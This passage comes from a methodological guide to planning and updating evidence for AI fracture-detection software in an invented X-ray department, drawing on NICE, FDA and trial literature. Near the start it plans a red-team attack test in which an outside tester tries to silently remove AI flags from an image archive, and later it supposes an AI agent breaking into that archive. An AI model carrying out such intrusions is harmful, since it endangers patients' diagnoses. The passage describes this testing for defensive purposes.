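C4 covers accidental damage and attacks, so the department needs a test for each. In both tests, a failure is a flag that disappears with no warning on the screen. Software that showed a warning for every image would never fail, so the plan also limits warnings on undamaged images to, say, 1 in 100.

For the damage test, the network manager takes the faults recorded in the archive's log, such as incomplete transfers, and applies them to past X-rays in the same proportions. If the software flags 460 of the 500 fractures in those X-rays, the manager can damage each of the 460 images once. Finding no silent losses would put the true rate below about 1 in 150. Showing that the rate is below the 1 in 1,000 considered earlier would take about 3,000 flagged fractures, and the department gets only about 1,800 a year.

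The department should therefore decide before the test whether 1 in 150 is good enough. If 2% of X-rays arrive damaged, those X-rays include 40 fractures a year, and the software would flag about 36 of them if the images were intact. At a rate of 1 in 150, one of those flags would disappear silently about every four years, which seems tolerable.

The attack test needs a different approach. An intruder with the stolen login could replace an X-ray with one of a healthy limb, and no software could detect the swap from the new image alone. Subtler changes are also hard to detect. Vassilev and colleagues explain that detecting misleading images is as difficult as building a model that such images cannot fool. Allowing the software to display a warning makes C4 much easier to meet for accidental damage than for attacks.

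The department could add a check that does not depend on reading the image. When an X-ray arrives, the archive would record its digital fingerprint where staff accounts cannot change it, and the software would refuse any image that no longer matched its fingerprint. This check would miss faults that occur before the image arrives, so the damage test should run with the check switched off.

The network manager set up the defences, so someone else should run the attack test. An outside tester working for eight days at $1,500 a day would add $12,000 to the plan's $96,000, and would have to finish before the pilot decision in week 12. The tester gets a staff login to the copied archive, the vendor's documentation and current AI tools, but not the model's parameters. All the defences are on for the first six days, then the fingerprint check is turned off for the last two to show what protection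 would remain if an intruder got past it.

| Test | Conclusion if no flag disappears silently | Conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Damage test | "None of 460 flagged images silently lost its flag. For faults like those in our log, the true rate is probably below 1 in 150." | "Altered images keep their flags" |
| Attack test | "One outside tester with a staff login, current AI tools and no access to the model's parameters did not silently remove a flag in six days with all defences on, or in two days without the fingerprint check." | "The failure rate under attack is zero" |

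A single failure would also mean different things in the two tests. In the damage test, one silent loss would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 100, so the software would miss its target, but the department could still estimate how often flags would disappear. In the attack test, one successful attack with all defences on would refute C4 for an intruder with that access, however many earlier attempts had failed.

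## Ranking evidence gaps and deciding what to do about them

Even if every test in the X-ray department's plan goes well, some claims will still lack good evidence when the department has to decide. Nobody can test an update that the vendor has not written, the reader study takes place in a quiet room, and the pilot is too small to establish C3. Closing each gap would take time or money, and some gaps matter far more than others.

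### Kinds of gap

A claim has an evidence gap when the evidence for all or part of it falls short in one of the ways below. The examples come from the invented department.

| Kind of gap | Example | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | C5, because future versions do not exist yet | Agree now on what to test when an update arrives |
| Weak | C3, if only ten clinicians take part in the reader study | Add clinicians |
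| Wrong conditions | C1, if the only results come from the vendor's two hospitals | Repeat the test on the department's own images |
| Contradictory | C3, if the reader study shows a gain and the pilot shows none | Find out why the results differ |
| Out of date | C1, if the vendor tested an earlier release | Rerun the same test on the current release |

Evidence gaps differ in kind, and the wrong remedy wastes money. Adding clinicians to the reader study would narrow its margin of error, but the study would still test them only in a quiet room.

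Results that seem contradictory sometimes describe different things. When NICE consulted on fracture software, one comment cited a review by Husarek and colleagues as evidence that AI produces many false alarms. NICE replied in its *consultation comments and responses* that the finding concerned AI working alone. The same review found that clinicians who used AI caught more fractures without raising more false alarms.

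Other contradictions are harder to explain. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, ran the fracture detector BoneView on X-rays from one Budapest centre. It found 87.8% of the fractures in images from November 2023 and 93.5% in images from February 2024, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They suggest that the algorithm had become more robust, but a different mix of injuries could also explain the change. Against a 90% threshold, the software would have failed a test that used only the November images and passed one that used only the February images.

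### How safety engineers mark gaps

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which calls each claim a goal. A diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning nobody has yet supplied an argument or evidence for it. In the X-ray department's diagram, C5 would have a diamond. The symbol works well for missing evidence, but it doesn't show where existing evidence is weak.

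The broader term "assurance deficit" covers any gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a claim, so it applies to C3 even after the reader study. Engineers list the deficits, estimate how much each one matters, and either reduce it or explain why they can accept it. Every claim about the real world has some deficit, so the list is useful only if they rank it.

A defeater is a specific reason why an argument might fail. Suppose the software flags 460 of 500 fractures in the test of C1. A sceptic could attack the claim itself by producing a batch of elbow fractures that the software missed. They could attack the evidence by showing that the radiologists saw the flags before deciding which X-rays had fractures. Even if the evidence is sound, they could attack the step from evidence to claim by pointing out that the department has replaced an X-ray machine since it took the test images.

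Listing defeaters makes the people writing a plan look for ways their claim could be wrong, and each defeater suggests a check. In this case, the department could ask whether the radiologists saw the flags and run a small test on the new machine. But no list of defeaters is complete, and ruling out nine of ten does not make a claim 90% likely to be true.

### The gap register

A gap register is a table with one entry for each open gap. Somebody updates it as results arrive. An entry for C3 might look like this.

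| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision | C3, for the purchase decision in week 28 |
| Kind of gap | Wrong conditions, and weak |
| What the department knows | The reader study's result in a quiet room, and the pilot's result on about 460 fractures |
| How the claim could fail | On busy shifts, clinicians stop examining images without flags |
| Cost if the claim is false | Perhaps 40 more missed fractures a year |
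| Action, owner and date | Obtain the results of a trial at other hospitals; clinical lead; six months from now |
| Protection until then | Radiologists check every image afterwards |
| Reopen if | The vendor changes the software or the department changes its shifts |
| Person who accepted the remaining risk | The medical director, with signature and date |

People tend to leave out the last field. Without it, a gap can stay open through several decisions because each person assumes someone else has accepted the risk.

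### NICE's plan for fracture software

NICE has published a real plan for the same kind of software. Before writing it, NICE asked an assessment group at the University of Exeter to review the evidence. The group found 16 studies of clinicians using such software, none from the UK (Farmer, Coelho and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care*). Few tested the staff who usually read X-rays first in urgent care, and none reported what happened to patients. The results varied too much to combine. Overall, clinicians tended to miss fewer fractures with the software, with no change in false alarms, but the group could not estimate the size of the improvement.

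The group also built a simple economic model. Most of the products looked like good value at the prices NICE normally accepts, and this mostly held when the group varied how hospitals would use the software. But under pessimistic assumptions about accuracy, none of the products was better value than clinicians working alone. More evidence about accuracy could therefore change NICE's decision.

In January 2025 NICE allowed the National Health Service (NHS) to use four products, BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture and TechCare Alert, while their makers collected more evidence. It limited a fifth product to research. In the draft recommendations, NICE judged the clinical risk low because health professionals still make the treatment decisions and the radiology review still takes place.

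NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* (2025) divides the gaps into two groups. The committee can't recommend routine use until the companies close the essential gaps, and closing the supporting ones would help their case. The plan shows the state of the evidence for each product:

| Gap | BoneView | Rayvolve | RBfracture | TechCare Alert |
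|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in urgent care (essential) | Available; study under way | Limited | Limited; study under way | Limited; study under way |
| Outcomes for patients and services (essential) | Limited; study under way | Limited | Limited; study under way | None; study under way |
| Effectiveness in subgroups, such as children (supporting) | None | None | None | None; study under way |
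| Set-up costs (supporting) | None | None | None | None |

The table makes it easy to compare products. Rayvolve, for example, had no study under way on any of the four gaps. But the labels are coarse. Farmer and colleagues found only one service outcome, reading time, so "limited" in the second row may mean little more than reading times. They also found some data on children, although the third row shows none. The text of NICE's plan describes the evidence for certain subgroups as "limited", which seems more accurate. A register should define its labels so that different people fill in the same cell the same way.

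NICE classes evidence about children as supporting, so a product could in principle enter routine use without it. That may suit a national committee comparing products, but not the invented department, where a fifth of the X-rays are of children and C2 can block the purchase.

The plan suggests two studies. In the first, clinicians would diagnose the same cases with and without AI, and researchers would compare both sets of diagnoses with a reference diagnosis, ideally from a panel of experts working without AI. Using an arbitrator only when the AI and the clinicians disagree is cheaper, but it does not directly measure how many fractures each misses. NICE also wants results for the AI alone, although nobody would use it that way. These results separate the software's errors from the clinicians' and can help show whether clinicians have begun to rely on it too much.

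The second study would compare hospitals before and after they adopt the software. It would count patients called back after the radiologist's review, unnecessary referrals to fracture clinics, and injuries that got worse between the first reading and the final report. Because results can change over time for other reasons, NICE suggests also collecting data from a hospital that has not adopted the software. NICE prefers randomised trials for comparing effects on patients when such trials can answer the question.

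The companies have to organise and complete this work within two years. They had six months to confirm that agreements were in place, and must report every year. They must also tell NICE about safety concerns, major changes to the software, and anything likely to stop them collecting the evidence. NICE can extend the period, or withdraw the guidance if the work runs late or seems unlikely to close the gaps. When the period ends, the companies submit their evidence and NICE decides on routine use.

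### What has come of the plan so far

The two years end in January 2027. An archived copy of the guidance page from May 2026 shows that NICE had renumbered the guidance but not changed its recommendations. Researchers have published evidence on both essential gaps since January 2025, but it settles neither.

The best new evidence on accuracy comes from *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of BoneView with NHS staff, including emergency doctors, nurses and physiotherapists. With the software, they found 85.5% of fractures, up from 81.5%, and correctly cleared 90.9% of patients without fractures, up from 84.2%. Reading time did not change. The study fills part of the gap that Farmer and colleagues identified, because the readers were the right kind of clinicians in the right country.

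Some of the gain could come from practice, though. The study's entry in a public registry of clinical studies, ISRCTN's *FRACT-AI* (2024), shows that all the readers saw the images first without AI and then, at least a month later, with it. Half the X-rays were abnormal, far more than on a normal shift, and the study excluded children. In a separate registered study, ISRCTN's *Testing an artificial intelligence tool for childhood fracture detection on X-rays*, at least 40 clinicians are due to read 500 children's X-rays with and without BoneView.

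A randomised trial is now addressing the gap in evidence on outcomes. Emergency departments and minor injury units in four NHS organisations switch RBfracture on and off in alternate months for six months, and each site is randomly assigned to start with it on or off (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*). The trial aims to include 45,000 patients and counts those who have an unnecessary contact with the health service because of a wrong diagnosis. The researchers hope the rate will fall from 5.5% to 4%. Switching every month accounts for seasonal changes, which a single before-and-after comparison cannot do.

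The trial had not reported results by August 2026. ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (2026) gives its completion date as 31 December 2026, about two weeks before NICE's two-year period ends, and lists the software's maker, Radiobotics, as the funder. The statistician will not know which months had the AI on, which protects against some bias. But the radiologists whose reports are treated as the correct answers can see the AI's output, so they may repeat its mistakes.

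Studies from other countries suggest that the gap in evidence on outcomes will be hard to close. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026) examined night shifts at an orthopaedic hospital in Milan, covering 28,655 patients before and after the hospital introduced BoneView. The share of patients called back fell from 0.22% to 0.18%, which could easily be chance. If the difference is real, a standard calculation suggests that confirming it would take about 350,000 patients. The Budapest study found that radiologists who could choose to consult BoneView caught 90.0% of fractures, compared with 89.0% in the earlier period without it. BoneView alone caught 93.5% of the fractures in the cases read by radiologists with access to it. In the invented example, the software could similarly pass C1 while C3 failed.

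In *NICE's early value assessment*, Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), who include Farmer and work for the Exeter group that assesses technologies for NICE, criticise the wider scheme to which the plan belongs. By May 2025, NICE had published 21 of these assessments and recommended further evidence collection in 19. When the commentary appeared that October, no company had finished collecting its evidence. The agreements set no quality standards, and a company that collects poor data faces no clear penalty beyond a greater risk of rejection later. Similar arrangements for medicines have led to missing data and unanswered questions. One round of public funding had supported seven projects, and nobody had confirmed a second round. Wong and McArthur report in *LEARNING WHILE USING* that NICE has since reorganised the scheme and now calls it early-use guidance.

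### Ranking gaps by what the answer is worth

Lovell and colleagues recommend an economic method called value of information, which NICE does not require. This method compares the decision someone would make now with the one they would make after learning more. If the decision would be the same whatever the evidence showed, collecting that evidence has no value for that decision.

Suppose the X-ray department gives C3 a 70% chance of being true. If C3 is true, clinicians will miss 60 fewer fractures a year. If it is false, suppose that clinicians relax and miss 40 more. Deploying now gains, on average,

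0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30 fractures a year.

Suppose that a trial at other hospitals will settle the question in six months. The department could wait, then buy the software only if C3 is true. After the trial, the average gain would be 0.7 × 60 = 42 fractures a year, which is 12 more than if the department buys now. But waiting gives up the 15 fractures it would have gained in those six months. Making up that loss takes 1.25 years after the trial, so waiting is better if the department will use the software for more than 1.75 years from today.

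The same calculation works for any delay. If g is the yearly gain from deploying now, h the yearly gain once the answer is known, d the delay and T the total time until the system would be replaced, waiting wins when

h × (T − d) > g × T, or T > d × h / (h − g).

With g = 30, h = 42 and d = 0.5, T must be more than 1.75 years. This result depends heavily on the 70% figure, which is a judgement.

| Chance that C3 is true | Yearly gain if deployed now | Yearly gain once the answer is known | Waiting six months wins if the software stays in use for more than |
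|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 9 months |
| 70% | 30 | 42 | 1 year 9 months |
| 90% | 50 | 54 | 6 years 9 months |

If the chance is below 40%, deploying now does harm on average, so the department should not buy without more evidence. If it is close to 100%, further study has almost no value. Evidence is most valuable when the department is nearly undecided.

Real studies are not conclusive. Suppose the trial has an 80% chance of finding the improvement if C3 is true (80% power) and almost no chance of finding one if C3 is false. Buying only after a positive result would gain 0.7 × 0.8 × 60 = 33.6 fractures a year. The formula then gives 4.7 years instead of 1.75.

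A weaker study might be worth nothing because its result might not change the decision. The department's own reader study has about 56% power if clinicians benefit by different amounts. If it found no clear improvement, the chance that C3 is true would fall from 70% to about 51%. That is still above the 40% threshold for buying, so the department should buy the software whatever the result. This calculation somewhat understates the study's value because it treats the result as pass or fail. If clinicians did much worse with the flags, the chance would fall well below 51%, and the department would have good reason not to buy.

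The department can rank its other gaps in the same way. For C2, suppose there is a 75% chance that the flags help clinicians catch 12 more children's fractures a year and a 25% chance that they cause clinicians to miss 20 more. On average, using the software for children would then catch 4 more fractures a year. Knowing whether C2 is true would let the department switch the flags off for children if it is false, which would raise the average gain to 9. The information is worth the difference, 5 fractures a year, and the study costs $20,000, the price of reading the extra children's X-rays. The result is due in week 10, well before the purchase, so the study causes no delay.

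C4 ranks last, at least for accidental damage. Setting a tighter limit on silent losses than the planned damage test allows would take more flagged fractures than accumulate in a year and a half, and would prevent at most one missed fracture every four years.

Researchers sometimes make this kind of judgement without the arithmetic. Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, gave junior surgeons in Leipzig access to fracture software on alternate days. Among 667 children, 8.6% of those seen without AI needed a corrected diagnosis the next day, compared with 5.7% of those seen with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. A standard calculation suggests that a study would need about 2,500 children to confirm it. Deffaa and colleagues doubt that a larger study would justify the effort, because only nine corrections changed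 a child's treatment and specialists already review every image the next day. The same study might be well worth doing in a small hospital where specialists' reports take several days.

The value-of-information calculations above count every fracture equally, although a child's broken elbow can do lasting damage and, according to Farmer and colleagues, some faint fractures may need no change in treatment. The calculations also depend on probabilities that the department can't always justify. It can defend 70% for C3 by pointing to earlier studies, but it has no good basis for estimating the chance that someone will attack its image archive. For attacks, it makes more sense to ask how bad the worst outcome would be and whether a cheap safeguard would prevent it.

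### Choices when a gap stays open

Testing is the obvious choice when the result could change the decision and will arrive in time. Otherwise, the department has other options.

The department can narrow the claim. If C2 is still in doubt in week 28, it could buy the software for adults only. On the figures above, this gives up an average gain of 4 fractures a year but removes the 25% chance of harming children. The software should refuse children's images, because a line in the instructions would not stop a busy clinician from using it for a ten-year-old.

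A safeguard can be a better response to an evidence gap than a study. Children's elbow fractures are too rare in the department for any feasible test to establish how often the software misses them. But if one in ten X-rays of children's elbows shows a fracture, the department takes only about 400 of these X-rays a year. At the rates in the matrix, two radiologists could read them all for about $2,600, although a same-day service would probably cost more. The department would no longer need to know how well the software handles children's elbows, but it would need evidence that the radiologists read the images on the same day. Similarly, a "still reading" message costs less than a study of how often clinicians open an image too early.

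Conditional deployment means using the system while collecting the missing evidence. In the invented example, the department would catch, on average, 30 more fractures a year until the evidence arrives and 42 more a year afterwards. This is better than waiting six months for a conclusive trial if the evidence from use arrives within 1.75 years. With a two-year period like NICE's, the department would catch three fewer fractures than if it had waited, which is practically a tie. These averages include a 30% chance that two years of use would cause 80 extra missed fractures. Some evidence can come only from use. For example, the NHS trial of RBfracture could not run without hospitals willing to switch it on.

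The arithmetic assumes that someone collects the evidence and that the department can stop using the tool. Lovell and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely recover what they spend on training and installation, that removing a technology can add further costs, and that early use moves the risk from the company to the health service and its patients. A company that already has the sale has less reason to pay for a study that might end it. The department should therefore pay by the month and specify in writing the evidence required, the deadline, the result that would end the contract, and the conditions to monitor. A few clinicians should also keep reading without flags so that the department still has a comparison.

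Delay makes most sense when someone else is already collecting the evidence. A hospital considering RBfracture in December 2026 could reasonably wait a few months for the NHS trial. But waiting can go on too long. Lovell and colleagues cite Buxton's law, which holds that a thorough evaluation always seems premature until it is too late to do one.

The department should refuse if the chance that C3 is true is below 40% and no useful study is coming, or if the vendor won't allow any testing. The clinicians would then go on missing 160 fractures a year, so the register should record the refusal and what evidence would reopen the question.

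### The 2026 dispute over speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats slowness as a greater danger than imperfect systems. It sets up a board that can waive non-statutory rules, including testing rules, and aims to field new AI models within 30 days of their public release. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons programmes, because the law requires it. But much of what Manuals 5000.100 and 5000.101 require in a test strategy is department policy, which the board can apparently waive.

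The formula above helps explain the case for deploying quickly. With the fracture example's figures, waiting for an answer is worthwhile only if the system will stay in use for more than three and a half times as long as the wait. If a better model arrives every six months, a six-month study would finish just as the model it tested was replaced. Delay can also leave staff with an older model that makes more mistakes, and an enemy may not wait. These arguments are strong for drafting memos or searching documents, where a person can catch errors and the department can withdraw the model in a day.

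The arguments for deploying without a test are much weaker when a mistake can kill. If C3 being false caused 400 fractures a year instead of 40, deploying now would add an average of 78 fractures a year, and the department should not deploy without a test, however short the software's useful life. An AI that recommends targets is closer to this case than one that drafts memos. A rule that gives both the same 30 days ignores this difference, unless the waiver board considers it case by case.

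Critics also doubt that the Pentagon can learn from systems once it has fielded them. Cuts in 2025 roughly halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. The department still has no dedicated operational test manual for generative AI, the technology that the 30-day target mainly concerns. Some of the AI projects that the Government Accountability Office reviewed may go unmonitored after fielding. Conditional deployment is only better than waiting if the Pentagon gets evidence from fielded systems, because without it the Pentagon would keep using harmful systems along with useful ones.

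Supporters of the strategy can fairly reply that the old process was slow and that some of its rules produced documents instead of evidence. But 30 days is enough for a serious test only if testers already have scenarios, independent data and a secure test environment when a model comes out. Fielding models that quickly therefore requires more testing capacity in advance, and the staff cuts make that target harder to meet safely.

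## Updating the plan

Suppose the X-ray department in our example buys the fracture software, and eight months later the vendor releases version 2. Every result in the department's matrix is for version 1, so someone has to work out which results still apply. A new version is the most obvious reason to reopen an evidence plan, but a change at the hospital can undermine the results just as much, and some results go out of date even when nothing seems to have changed.

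### Tracing what a change affects

Tracing which results a change affects is easy only if the department has noted, for each cell of the matrix, what its result depended on, such as the software version, the cut-off score, the X-ray machines, the staff, the radiologists who supplied the answers, and the date. When one of these changes, the person who keeps the plan suspends every cell whose note lists it. Nobody relies on a suspended result until someone has confirmed or repeated it.

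| Trigger | Example | Evidence in doubt | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Version 2 | C1 to C4, wherever a test ran the software | The radiologists' readings, and what clinicians miss without the software |
| Changed setting | A higher cut-off, to reduce false flags | C3, because clinicians saw different flags | C1 and C2, after recalculation |
| New user group | Physiotherapists start reading X-rays | C3 | C1, C2 and C4 |
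| Surprising result | An audit finds that the radiologists overlooked faint wrist fractures | C1, C2 and C3, wherever a test used their readings | C4, which only counts flags that disappear |
| New threat | A much better AI hacking tool | The attack test for C4 | The damage test for C4, and C1 to C3 |
| Decision point | The contract comes up for renewal | Any result too weak for this decision, even if it was good enough for the pilot | The rest |
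| Age | Two years have passed | C3 first, because habits change; then C1 and C2 if patients or machines have changed | The damage test, if the network is the same |

If the department saved the software's score for every image, it can recalculate C1 and C2 for a new cut-off in minutes. But if it tries several cut-offs on the same images and keeps the best one, it has to confirm that choice on images it has not used.

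Predictions about what a change will leave alone are sometimes wrong. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies software that plans retailers' stock orders. One test limited how often the software could switch between forecasting models. In 599 cases, a simple rule predicted that the limit would have no effect, because the software was already switching less often than the limit allowed. Running the software with and without the limit showed that it took a different internal path in 19 of those cases. These differences may not have changed any orders, but they could not have been found without running the software. The X-ray department should therefore rerun a sample of the tests that it expects a change to leave alone.

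*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many applications depend on a language model run by another company, which may change it without telling the application's owner. An easy way to detect such changes is to run the same set of inputs regularly. The department could put the same 200 old X-rays through the software every Monday. Version 1 gives the same image the same score each time, so a single different score means that something has changed, perhaps the software or the way the archive compresses images. A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the application's owner would have to compare averages over many runs.

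An AI agent with a memory can change without any update. Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which each piece of evidence about such an agent expires, and making someone responsible for each condition. They also recommend that commanders keep revisiting the decision to field the agent for as long as it is in use. Fracture software has no memory, so evidence about it stays valid longer. The department might let the evidence for C3 expire after a year and the evidence for C1 after two, though both periods are guesses that it should revise with experience.

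Evidence about attackers can become outdated suddenly. Suppose an AI agent tries to break into a copy of the department's image archive in spring and fails, and a newer agent succeeds in autumn. The first result is still true of the first agent, but it no longer supports the conclusion that AI attackers cannot break in.

A claim about one named version in a fixed setup goes out of date slowly because the version stays the same. A claim about what attackers can do, like the one the C4 attack test supports, can go out of date whenever a better tool appears. The department can't pay an outside tester $12,000 every time a new model comes out, so it could repeat the test once a year, and sooner if a model succeeds on a public test that earlier models had all failed. Between tests, it should rely mainly on defences that do not depend on the attacker's skill at fooling the model, such as the fingerprint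 check on stored images.

### Version 2 and claim C5

The department can now test C5, the claim that everything else would hold after an update, which it couldn't do before the purchase. Suppose it tested version 1 on 184 of the 500 fractures in its past X-rays, kept the rest in reserve, and allowed at most 11 misses. Version 1 flagged 174 of the 184, or 94.6%, and passed. The department runs version 2 on the same 184 fractures, which is fair because the vendor has seen neither the images nor the results. Version 2 flags 163, or 88.6%, and fails C1 because it missed 21.

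Chance is unlikely to explain version 2's 21 misses, because software that really flagged 95% of fractures would miss that many or more in fewer than one test in 1,000. Testing both versions on the same fractures also makes them easier to compare. Suppose version 2 found four of the ten fractures that version 1 missed, but missed 15 that version 1 had found. If the versions were equally good, their 19 disagreements would split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time. Version 2's true detection rate could be anywhere from 83% to 92%, so the test does not prove that it is below 90%. But the rule requires a version to demonstrate its performance, which version 2 has not done.

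C5 therefore fails too. The evidence for version 1 is unaffected, and the department can keep using that version if the contract gives it the right to.

C2 has no usable result for version 2 because only about 37 of the 184 fractures were in children. If version 2 flagged 33 of them, or 89%, the true rate could be between 75% and 96%. The radiologists have already read the X-rays containing the department's 400 children's fractures, so running version 2 on those would take an afternoon. Version 2 might do well on them, for instance if the vendor retrained it on children's images and made it worse for adults in the process.

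For C3, the reading study used version 1's flags, but what it revealed about clinicians is still useful. Suppose they missed half of the fractures that version 1 left unflagged and overruled 2.4% of its correct flags. Their overall miss rate was then

5.4% × 50% + 94.6% × 2.4% ≈ 5.0%.

If they treated version 2's flags the same way, the rate would be

11.4% × 50% + 88.6% × 2.4% ≈ 7.8%.

Without any software, it is 8%. The update would remove almost all of the benefit the department is paying for. The calculation assumes that the fractures version 2 leaves unflagged are as hard to see as those version 1 left. That may be wrong, so C3 is unresolved for version 2, but the estimate is still a good enough reason to keep version 1 running.

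C4 needs a new damage test because version 2 may handle incomplete images differently. The attack test partly carries over. The fingerprint check belongs to the archive, which has not changed, so the department only has to confirm that version 2 still refuses images that fail it. The two days of attacks with the check switched off tested the model itself, so those results do not apply to version 2.

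Running the cheapest tests first saves money. Because C1 failed first, the department can skip a second reading study at $8,000 and a second attack test at $12,000. If the vendor later stopped supporting version 1, the department would have to choose between version 2 and no software. Clinicians would miss about 157 fractures a year with version 2 and 160 without software, so it would be hard to justify paying for version 2.

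### Why test images wear out

The vendor now asks for the 21 images that version 2 missed, to fix the problem. Sending them would probably help patients. But if version 3 learned those 21 images and was otherwise no better than version 2, it would flag all 184 fractures in the old test and still only about 89% of the fractures in new patients.

Once the vendor has the 21 missed images, the department has to retire the whole test set. If it removed only those 21, the remaining 163 would be exactly the images version 2 flagged, so version 2 would score 100% on them.

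Scores can mislead even if the vendor never receives an image. Suppose it submits five versions, each with a true rate of 90%, and their errors are unrelated. On 184 fractures, the best of the five would score about 92.6% on average, purely by luck. *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, describes a stronger form of this problem. Developers modified and retrained models in rounds, testing them each time on the same small dataset, and measured performance rose well above true performance. A method called Thresholdout, which limits and slightly blurs what developers learn from the test data, reduced the bias but made the estimates less certain.

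A hospital can get much of the same protection by telling the vendor only whether a version passed, and by using fresh images for any version built after the vendor learned a result. The 316 fractures in reserve are enough for one more test of 184, with 132 left over. After that, each new version needs about 1,840 newly read X-rays, which take five weeks to collect and cost about $12,000 at the matrix's rate. If the vendor releases four versions a year, the department should probably test one or two and skip the others. Fresh images also reflect the department's current patients and machines.

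### Looking at results more than once

If the department checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first pass, a false pass becomes more likely. For a two-sided 5% test, which counts a difference in either direction, the chance of a false result is about 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. For a one-sided test such as C1's, five looks give a false pass about 13% of the time. The total is less than five times 5% because each look includes the data from the earlier ones.

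The simplest remedy is to look once, on a date fixed in advance. If the department needs earlier looks, it can divide the 5% among them, allowing 1% for each of five. That keeps the total at or below 5% but makes some looks useless. After the first fifth of the sample, about 37 fractures, even a perfect score would not pass, because software with a true rate of 90% would flag all 37 about 2% of the time, more than the 1% allowed. Pocock's method accounts for the overlap between looks and allows about 1.7% at each one. O'Brien and Fleming's method is very strict at first and allows about 4% at the last look, so it suits a test that will probably run to the end. The department has to choose a method before the first look.

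A test can stop early for failure without a statistical correction. If the limit is 11 misses, the test has failed at the twelfth. At version 2's miss rate, the twelfth miss would come after about 105 fractures. If the radiologists were reading new images, stopping then would save them much of the reading.

Monitoring after the purchase can cause false alarms. If the department tests each month's results at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one alarm in a year even when nothing is wrong. An alarm should therefore lead to a larger check, and the department should switch the software off only if it fails that check.

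### Recording changes to claims and thresholds

Changing a plan for good reasons can still mislead later readers. Suppose version 1 of the software had flagged only 80% of children's fractures, failing C2, and someone then edited C2 to cover only children aged 12 and over, for whom the software had flagged 93%. The department is entitled to limit the software to older children, but the 93% is weak evidence because someone chose that group for its high score. A reader who saw only the edited claim would think C2 had passed.

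To prevent this, every version of the plan should have a number, and nobody should overwrite an old claim. A failed claim stays in the plan with its result, and the narrower claim gets a new name and a new test on unused images. The same applies to thresholds. Each entry in the change log should include what its author already knew, because a change made before the results arrive deserves more trust than the same change made afterwards. For C5, the log might read:

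| Plan version | Change | Reason | Results known at the time | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | C5 marked "failed" | Version 2 flagged 163 of 184 fractures | C1 for version 2 | Clinical lead |
| 1.4 | New claim, C5b: "No version runs on patients here until it has passed the tests for C1 to C4" | The department cannot control what the vendor releases | C1 for version 2 | Medical director |

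C5b promises much less than C5 did, but the department can make it true by its own efforts.

The log records how the claims changed, but people also need to know the current status of each one. The capability evidence record that Xu and colleagues proposed in October 2026 is a useful model. The owners of a new feature set the objective, the baseline, the conditions, the smallest benefit that matters and the level of harm that would be too great before they test it. After testing, they give the feature a status, and each status has a default action. The X-ray examples in the last column are invented.

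| Status | Meaning | Default action | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | The feature had no real chance to act | Rethink the use | Flags arrive after patients have left |
| Operationally equivalent | Plans and outcomes stayed the same | Keep the simpler system | Clinicians reach the same diagnoses without flags |
| Supported | Stable benefit within the stated conditions | Monitored trial or phased rollout | C1 for version 1 |
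| Conditional | Benefit only in some conditions | Restrict it, and keep the old method elsewhere | Flags help with adults only |
| Unresolved | Evidence is thin, conflicting or imprecise | Collect more, redesign or postpone | C3 for version 2 |
| Risk overlay, added to any status | Harm beyond the limit fixed in advance | Narrow the use, add safeguards and prepare to go back | Clinicians on night shifts stop checking unflagged images |

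In one study, the complete system cut average costs, but one of its controls changed only 15 of 681 stock plans and earned no credit. A feature for planning several periods ahead helped in several settings with long delivery times, but raised costs by 7.6% in one test with tight capacity. The study rated this feature conditional, with a risk overlay.

The list has no status for a claim that failed its test. C1 for version 2 would probably end up as "unresolved", which encourages people to keep testing until it passes, so the department should add "failed". The record is also new, and Xu and colleagues tried it only by replaying past retail data. It is unknown whether it leads organisations to better decisions.

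### What existing schemes commit developers to

Normally a manufacturer must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers all three of the agency's main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

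The FDA expects a predetermined change control plan for an AI-enabled medical device to have three parts. The first describes each planned change, such as retraining the model on more images. The second, the modification protocol, covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. A table links every planned change to the methods that will test it, like a claim-evidence matrix. The plan also has a version number, which the FDA cites in its authorisation letter.

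Manufacturers should compare each new version with the original device as well as the previous version, because small losses can add up. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the one before, a device can fall from 95% to 90% over five updates while passing every comparison with the previous version.

For updates, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* suggests arguing that there is "no statistically significant degradation" from the earlier version, but a small test can miss a real decline. If version 2 had missed 17 of the 184 fractures, compared with version 1's ten, the difference could easily have been chance. If it were real, though, it would mean 76 more unflagged fractures a year. It is better to require evidence that the new version is no worse than the original by more than a set margin, as in the FDA's hypothetical case of software that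 watches for sudden deterioration in intensive-care patients.

In that case, the manufacturer retrains the software and finds that it can now predict deterioration before it begins. However good the result, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

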